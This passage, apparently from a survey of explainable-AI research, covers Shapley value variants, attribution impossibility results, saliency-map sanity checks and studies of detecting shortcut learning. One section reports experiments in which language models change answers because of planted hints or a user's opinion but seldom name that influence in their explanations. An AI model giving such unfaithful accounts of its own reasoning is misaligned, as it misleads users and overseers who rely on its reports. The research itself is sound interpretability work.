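In the conditional version, adding $x_2$ first raises the expected output by 1/2, because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$. Adding it second changes nothing, so $x_2$ scores the average, 1/4. By the same reasoning, $x_1$ also scores 1/4. In the interventional version, $x_2$ adds nothing in either order and scores 0, while $x_1$ adds 1/2 in both orders and scores 1/2.

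So a feature that the model never uses can get as much conditional credit as the only one it uses. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who never adds anything gets nothing, because the rule applies to $v$, not to the model, and $x_2$ adds something to $v_{\text{cond}}$.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their software approximated it with the interventional one, which is much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition, and that researchers who tried to improve it made it worse. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The entered numbers affect only the output, so one can calculate the effect of changing an input without knowing how the real features may affect one another.

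That argument is stronger than their experiments, in which interventional scores came closer than conditional ones to the correct attributions for linear models. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, they defined the correct attribution as $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. Interventional Shapley values equal this exactly for such a model, so the comparison was almost certain to favor them.

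### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither interventional nor conditional values are right in general. Interventional values describe the model, while conditional values also describe the correlations in the data. Take the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ and the input $(1,1,1)$, where every feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the features are independent, both methods give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are normally distributed with a correlation of $\rho$, their conditional scores become $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5, although the weight of $x_3$ in the model is still 1.5 times that of $x_2$.

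For someone who has been refused a loan, Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by each version of the Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result is a good illustration of what the scores mean but not independent evidence for them, because it was close to guaranteed. Chen and colleagues measured risk in log odds, which are a linear function of the features in a logistic regression, so a feature's interventional score is exactly the amount by which setting it to its average lowers the risk.

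Conditional values did better than interventional values in a search for genes. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40, because a gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit from its correlation with one that it kept. A biologist choosing genes to test doesn't care which ones the model kept. But an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features, did about as well with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

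Giving credit to features the model doesn't use can also help someone looking for discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional values still gave BMI credit because it correlates with features the model used, such as waist size. If a bank removes race from its model but keeps features that reveal it, conditional values could expose the link, whereas interventional values would give race a score of zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simply checking which features correlate with race would also expose the link.

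### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to intervening is that it creates unrealistic inputs. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the interventional calculation runs the model on $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, although the two features are always equal in the data. With real records, it might run a model on a pregnant man or a ten-year-old with a mortgage. A network was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) lists the use of unrealistic inputs as an important difference between the two versions.

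When the features are always equal, a model that outputs the product $x_1x_2$ agrees with the model $x_1$ on every real case. The two models therefore have the same conditional values, 1/4 for each feature. But the interventional values are 1/4 for each feature in the product model, and 1/2 and 0 in the model $x_1$. This difference comes entirely from the input $(1,0)$, where the model $x_1$ outputs 1 and the product outputs 0.

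That difference is worth knowing about only if the model might someday receive such an input. An attacker might supply one on purpose, or one could occur by accident if one of two matching sensors breaks. In those cases the interventional values show a risk that the conditional ones can't. If the two features will always match, the difference between the models has no practical effect, and no amount of data from normal use would reveal it.

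The interventional version is the natural choice, though, for finding out whether changing a feature would change the output. It describes the function itself, whereas the conditional version can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent, and propose that studies report which one they used. The name "interventional" can still mislead because, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes, these scores ignore real-world causal relationships between features, such as the effect of a new job on income.

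### What a score can't tell you

A feature that a model ignores always gets an interventional score of zero. People often infer the model's behavior from the score instead, which is much less safe. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of models, a score from SHAP or Integrated Gradients can't reliably show how the output would respond to a change in the feature.

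The theorem covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear, in the sense used here, if a feature's score in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature is the same as if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the interventional form of SHAP have both properties. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense, since they gave $x_2$ a nonzero score in a model where its function was zero.

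The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart near the input, and that are piecewise linear elsewhere. Networks built from ReLUs satisfy this if they are large enough.

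Now suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and has some rule for deciding this from the scores. Let $p$ be the probability that the rule gives the right answer for a rising model, in the worst case over all such models, and let $q$ be the same for a falling model. The theorem says that

$$p+q\le 1 .$$

No rule based on the scores can guarantee a total above 1, which you can get by tossing a coin (1/2 + 1/2) or always answering "rising" (1 + 0).

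Suppose two models each take a single feature $x$, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. The first model outputs $x$. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at $x=1$. By completeness, the score is $f(1)-f(0)=1$ for both models. But a small increase in $x$ from the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. This is possible because the score depends on the model's behavior all the way from the baseline to the input, and a flexible model can behave in almost any way far from the input without changing its behavior nearby.

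The same trade-off appears in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of an input on the flat part of a function, where Integrated Gradients gives the input full credit and the gradient gives it none. Integrated Gradients is better for explaining what raised the output above its value at the baseline, while the gradient is better for predicting whether a small change to the input would alter the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always predicts this correctly for small enough changes.

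A guarantee that must hold for every possible model is demanding, and the scores may be more reliable on real networks than on those in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. They prove that even for a very simple family, $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the score's sign gives the wrong direction for the response at least a quarter of the time for certain baselines. They also tested real networks on three image data sets and five tabular ones, which covered subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish. For each data set, they trained ten networks, changed features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed.

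SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, but only on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but those tests were harsh because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, and slightly changing one pixel hardly affects the model's output.

The tests of direction were also a little unfair to SHAP, because they treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model the score is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, so an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income even when a higher income would help them. The score correctly shows that their income counted against them, but it doesn't show that earning less would help. Still, people read scores in ways that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a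 2021 study of cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival result.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know, then run the model on enough altered inputs to find out. Suppose the question is whether any change to a feature within a range of width $\delta$ moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit. The simplest test tries $n$ random values in the range and reports an effect if it finds one. It never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability at least

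$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

With $L=1$, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five random values are enough to find the effect 92% of the time. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark covering ten pixels would need roughly 20,000 runs. A developer with a small network can manage that, but a watermark of a thousand pixels would need far too many runs unless the developer treats it as a single feature and erases all of it at once.

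This remedy makes the importance score unnecessary for anyone who can run the model and already has a question in mind. The score may still help people without a question decide which of several hundred features to test first. People who can't run the model, such as a rejected applicant, have the least reason to rely on the score because they can't check it. A counterfactual explanation suits them better, since the bank has to run the model on the altered input to produce it.

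### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

A much weaker requirement is that an explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training data, trained a new network until it had memorised the wrong labels, and compared its heat maps with a normally trained network's.

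Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every parameter was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no trained model, produces very similar pictures.

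Once the top layers were random, the positive and negative scores from Integrated Gradients no longer matched the original ones at all, but the bird in the photograph was still visible in a map that showed only the size of the scores. It remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. In a picture of a white digit on black, with a black baseline, the background gets a score of zero whatever the network does, so the digit always stands out. A person judging the map by eye could easily mistake this for evidence that the network had learned to use the digit.

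*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how much the test proves, because it found that the results depend on the task. The paper used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to pick out that object. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed the test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. The first is that the test favors noisy maps. It counts low similarity between the two maps as a success, and two maps of random noise have almost no similarity, so a method that ignored the model and drew random dots would score very well. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well.

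Second, randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. Suppose the network is $f(x)=g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $h$ doesn't respond to a patch of plain grass, $g(h(x))$ can't either, however random $g$ is. A faithful map should therefore leave the grass dark before and after randomisation, so the two maps should look somewhat alike. In a ResNet, the skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores.

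They also found that Guided Backpropagation was better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients at identifying regions whose removal changed the output. This is evidence in its favour, but that test is also flawed because removing regions creates unfamiliar images. Neither objection justifies using a method to find out what a network learned if its maps stay the same after every layer has been randomised. The randomisation test can rule out such methods, but passing it is very weak evidence of fidelity.

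### Do language models name what changed their answers?

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its own answer by changing the prompt. They often add a hint, such as a suggested answer to an exam question. They ask the question with and without the hint to see whether it changes the answer, then check whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues used such hints in 2023 to study unfaithful explanations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, finding that models still rarely acknowledge the hint.

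Karvonen and colleagues used two kinds of hint. In one, a user described a personal conflict from an online forum and said who they thought was in the wrong. In the other, a multiple-choice exam question came with a cue, such as a professor's supposed answer or a tick next to one option. The researchers sampled each model ten times with the hint and ten times without. They kept cases where the model usually gave the hinted answer, and split them by whether the hint had changed its answer. Then they asked the model to explain its answer. The table shows how often the explanation mentioned the hint.

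| Model | Hint | Hint changed the answer | Hint made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cue | 38% | 3% |

In most cases where the hint changed the answer, the explanation didn't mention the hint. The larger model's explanations mentioned exam cues more often than the smaller model's, but never mentioned the influence of the user's opinion. Both models are open and answered without a separate reasoning stage, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

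Explanations that always cite the hint don't show when the hint mattered. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of verified explanations of its behaviour. Its explanations then cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, but also in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. Measuring only the first rate would have made the training look very successful. The same training worked better on the larger model, which cited the exam cue in 70% of the cases where it mattered and 29% of those where it didn't.

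### Experiments on real conversations

Planted hints are artificial, and the researcher knows the likely cause in advance. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built an automated system, CHIVE, that looks for surprising behaviour in answers to mostly real user prompts. When it finds some, an investigating model makes several edits to the prompt, collects up to 30 new answers for each, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

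When Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code, it got the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* first in the list, the model picked it 30 times out of 30, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it 4 times. The show's popularity is a plausible reason for choosing it, but doesn't explain this drop, because the show was equally popular in both positions.

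These experiments can test any kind of explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave language models a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Some of these predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about them, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The table gives the predictors' AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where 0.5 is chance.

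| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini clearly worse. This is probably because the tools show which concepts are active in the network but not how those concepts affect its behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

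In one case, the tool's descriptions misled a model that was using them to predict Gemma's behaviour. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", a famous streamer. The descriptions were full of famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had picked one as an example. But "xqc" was the default setting of an unrelated function elsewhere in the prompt, and Gemma stopped filling it in when that default was changed.

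The models' own explanations did no better. When Karvonen and colleagues gave them to five predictors of varying strength, the explanations didn't improve predictions for either Qwen model. Explanations from the specially trained versions helped the weakest predictors but hurt the strongest, because the explanations' confident descriptions of specific effects were often wrong.

This is compatible with the gains Mayne and colleagues found, because they asked for ordinary judgments about people, whereas CHIVE selects for strange behaviour and mistakes. A model's usual reasons may be a fair guide to its usual answers but not to its odd ones. If so, self-explanations help least when something has gone wrong, which is when users most need them.

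Training did make the models better at a narrower task, answering yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They became about as accurate as Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did, and the same was true for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the models had learned facts about their behaviour that an outsider could also learn, and weren't using information only they had. However, an earlier study of the same two models found that they predicted their own behaviour better than other models did when the task involved planted hints, so it is still unclear whether models have such information.

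Editing the prompt is also cheap. A full CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars, so it is practical to follow the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues and test the model directly. But edits can't settle every question. Someone who wants to know whether a model behaved well because it internally represented the situation as a possible test may find no edit that removes that representation and leaves everything else the same.

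## Can explanations reveal that a model relies on the wrong signal?

Testing a model directly requires a suspicion to test. One common suspicion is that the model gives right answers for the wrong reason because it relies on a spurious correlation. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the data but is unrelated to what the model is supposed to predict. Researchers call a model's use of such a link a shortcut.

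Accuracy on a test set usually won't expose a shortcut, because developers usually make the test set by holding back a random part of the same data. Suppose a hospital's stamp appears on 95% of the X-rays that show a disease and on 5% of the others. A model that looks only at the stamp is right 95% of the time on both the training data and the test data. At another hospital, where half the patients are sick and the stamp is equally common on sick and healthy patients' X-rays, the model would be right half the time.

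Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in a well-known collection of online discussion group posts. Its accuracy on the test set was 94.0%, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

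### Words that anyone can see are irrelevant

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version of the classifier after removing many of the words that wouldn't be useful elsewhere. It did worse than the original on the test set, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. They then asked online workers which version would do better in the real world. The workers had basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw explanations of at most six words from both versions for a few posts.

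The researchers tried two explanation methods, LIME and a simpler one that removes words until the prediction changes, and chose the posts either at random or by a rule. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers. In all four, the workers were good at picking the better version, whereas anyone going by test accuracy would have picked the worse one.

The choice of posts mattered a good deal. Nobody will read thousands of explanations, so the rule looks for a small set $V$ of posts whose explanations cover as many important words as possible:

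$$c(V)=\sum_{j\in J(V)} I_j,\qquad I_j=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |W_{ij}|}.$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of post $i$, and $J(V)$ is the set of words that appear in at least one explanation in $V$. Each word counts once, so a second post with the same explanation adds nothing. Workers did much better with posts chosen this way than with random ones.

This is good evidence that lay people can recognise an irrelevant word when an explanation lists it. But the workers had two classifiers to compare and knew that one was better, whereas a developer often has a single model and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

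Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people on a single model, the husky and wolf classifier that Colin and colleagues later used. Ribeiro's team had trained it on 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky on snow and the other for a wolf without snow.

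| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The two mistakes were also strong clues, and 12 students had named the background before seeing any explanation. Still, the rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the better-controlled experiment by Colin and colleagues also found that some heat maps helped people understand this kind of classifier.

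### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that nobody had planted, unlike the snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. The study compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns across regions of the image, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. On horses, the two had almost the same average precision, a standard score for detection, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

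Lapuschkin and colleagues made heat maps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Alqaraawi and colleagues tested on users. The network's maps marked the horse and rider, but the older model's were often brightest in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, because they came from the same online picture library.

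To check, the researchers edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older model detected a horse. The paper shows these edits for only a few pictures, but across the test set the older model also detected a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones.

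Inspecting maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class and shrink it to a coarse grid, such as 20 by 20.
2. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. Write $w_{ij}=1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if not.
3. Form the matrix $L=D-W$, where $W$ contains the links and $D$ has each map's number of links on its diagonal.
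4. Count the eigenvalues of $L$ that are close to zero. That is roughly the number of groups.
5. Assign the maps to groups and have a person look at each group.

Step 4 works because, for any list $v$ that gives each map a number,

$$v^{\top}Lv=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2 .$$

This is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If the maps fall into four groups with no links between them, we can choose one number freely for each group, so $L$ has exactly four zero eigenvalues. If there are a few links between the groups, these four eigenvalues are close to zero, and a gap separates them from the rest.

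SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs, based on what the older model used to recognise them: the horse and rider, hurdles and other signs of a riding event, a tag on an upright picture, or a tag on a wide one. The same analysis found only one large group when it was applied to the photographs instead of the heat maps.

The researchers already knew about the tag, but SpRAy also revealed something they had missed when they looked through the deep network's heat maps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. Photographs of aeroplanes mostly got plain blue padding, and the network had learned to treat this as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

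SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it should work best for signals that appear in the same place each time. A tag whose position varied between pictures would be harder to find. A person also has to decide which groups are a problem. Hurdles help identify a horse at a show but not in a field, so whether they count as a wrong signal depends on where someone will use the model.

### Signals that people missed

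*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on pictures that showed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, so the network could use the background to identify the animal. When shown pictures with no animal, it could still tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time. Most of the 15 attribution methods tested correctly marked the background.

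They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. Participants looked at photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said that the maps for the model that relied on the background had not highlighted the part they expected. So the maps raised doubts, but some people recommended that model anyway.

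Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, such as one that had learned from wrong labels, but mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the predictions because they know dogs, and that people might not do so with less familiar subjects. Looking for wrong predictions does little to help people find a shortcut, because a model that uses one is usually right as long as the shortcut holds.

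A follow-up, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations can expose a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. The researchers trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and to tell dog breeds apart. In each case they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, $j$. To make sure that a network relied on the signal, they measured

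$$P\bigl(f(\text{image with the signal added})=j\;\big|\;f(\text{image})\neq j\bigr),$$

which is how often adding the signal to an image from outside class $j$ makes the network predict $j$. They called a network spurious if this was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

When an image contained the tag, heat maps for the spurious network, which relied on the tag, generally marked it. Maps for the normal network, which ignored the tag, often marked it too. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled one that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. On the hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the spurious network and 0.46 for the normal one. On the dog images, it scored 0.79 and 0.77. Plain gradients on the dog images scored higher for the normal network, at 0.76 against 0.71. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence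 that the model uses the tag. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, the researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants again rated a dog classifier from 1 to 5. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV scores. TCAV measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class. The table gives median ratings.

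| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had TCAV scores and knew about the possible signals rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for a signal the user doesn't suspect. That is slightly too strong, because people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one even when they hadn't been told about possible signals, and people who saw only predictions did not. But that drop, from "probably" to "unsure", would not stop many companies from selling a model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion,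 arguing that some explanations may detect unknown signals, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

The most worrying failure came in a study of clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure. Participants estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two cases alone, three with a standard model's predictions, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

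| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The figures are changes in percentage points from the participants' accuracy on their own, which was 73.0%. Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Heat maps could therefore undo more than half of the harm, but the best estimate is about a fifth.

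One of the biased models tended to report pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps marked areas of low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another reported heart failure in overweight patients, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) says that model's heat maps highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these explanations were obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was misbehaving.

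The signs that the model relied on age may have been less obvious than the team thought. A clinician who sees a bright patch on a bone has to realize that bone density falls with age, that the model is therefore responding to age, and that it gives age too much weight. Older people get pneumonia more often, so relying on age might not seem wrong. The damage was mostly to specificity, meaning that the clinicians accepted diagnoses that patients did not have.

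### Why some searches succeed

The successes differ from the failures in several ways at once. The table lists these cases and one more success, an audit of COVID-19 detectors by DeGrave and colleagues.

| Study | Wrong signal | Could people see it in the explanation? | Did they suspect it beforehand? | Could they test it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Header words | Yes | No | No | Picked the better model |
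| Ribeiro and colleagues | Snow | Yes | 12 of 27 did | No | 25 of 27 named it |
| Lapuschkin and colleagues | Copyright tag | Yes | No | Yes | Found and confirmed |
| DeGrave and colleagues | X-ray markers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Found and confirmed |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Background | Yes | No | No | Doubts, no firm rejection |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Tag, stripes or blur | Not the blur | Half were told | No | One method worked, if told |
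| Jabbour and colleagues | Age or weight | Only indirectly | No | No | No clear benefit |

Explanations can more easily reveal a wrong signal if it occupies a particular place, since a heat map can circle a tag but not sharpness or contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for signals like sharpness and contrast without explaining any model. It trains a detector for one kind of shortcut and checks whether the detector's output can separate the positive cases in a data set from the negative ones. If it can, a model could use the same shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection of chest X-rays that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This approach only finds shortcuts that someone has thought to build a detector for.

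People have to recognise that a signal is irrelevant as well as see it. The testers in the 2020 study could see that the maps marked the background, but that wasn't enough. Irrelevance is easy to recognise with the word "Posting" and harder with a bright patch of bone.

Prior suspicion seems to matter less than the 2022 study suggests. Nobody suspected the copyright tag, and heat maps exposed it. The likely reason for the difference is which images people looked at. To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues computed heat maps for images without it, and a map can't mark something that isn't in the picture. The horse photographs came from the same collection as the training data, so a fifth of them had the tag. If a signal appears in a share $p$ of a class's images, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen images contains it is

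$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each image's explanation has a probability $p=0.2$ of revealing a shortcut, inspecting ten images gives an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. With $p=0.01$, the chance is less than 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 images. Someone looking for unknown shortcuts should therefore inspect explanations of many training images, preferably using a method like SpRAy to sort them.

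Being able to run a follow-up experiment probably matters most. Lapuschkin and colleagues could remove the tag and see what happened, while the participants in these studies could only look at a heat map and give a rating. A heat map that marks the background may show a shortcut or be a false alarm, so "unsure" was a reasonable response.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the participants, because researchers rarely write papers about models they searched without finding a shortcut. The published successes show that explanations can expose an unsuspected shortcut, but not how often they do.

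### From a suspicion to a test

The successful cases suggest a procedure:

1. Compute explanations for many inputs, including training data, and look for anything that shouldn't matter.
2. Turn what you find into a prediction that could turn out false, such as "pasting this tag onto other images will change the output".
3. Make the change and run the model, then make similar changes that shouldn't matter and compare the effects.
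4. Test the model on data from elsewhere, where the suspected link doesn't hold.
5. Remove the signal from the data, retrain the model, and start again.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, carried out most of these steps on networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, many researchers had trained such networks on positive cases from one source and negative cases from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, with positive cases from a collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cut out of scientific publications, and negative cases from 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital. They built a second data set with positive and negative cases from the same region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

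In this case, the test on outside data gave the first sign of a problem. DeGrave and colleagues report that networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the data set they were trained on, but only 0.76 or 0.70 on X-rays from the other data set. Chance is 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing, and even the Spanish data did not prevent this.

A drop like that can have causes other than reliance on the wrong signal. Published X-rays tend to show severe cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only those Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The drop remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

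Next they computed heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the edges of the image, drawn arrows, and the letters that radiographers use to show left and right, whose style differed between the sources. A pair of image generators, trained to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, often altered the letters and edges, and also altered the lungs. This was evidence that the networks could have learned both real signs of disease and shortcuts.

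This led to the prediction that swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray would change the output more than swapping other patches of the same size. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters in one pair of X-rays and compared the result with 1,000 random swaps. The network outputs log odds, which the table also converts into probabilities of COVID-19.

| X-ray | Before the swap | After the swap |
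|---|---|---|
| Negative, given the positive one's letter | −13.86 (one in a million) | −0.01 (50%) |
| Positive, given the negative one's letter | 10.00 (99.995%) | 4.37 (98.8%) |

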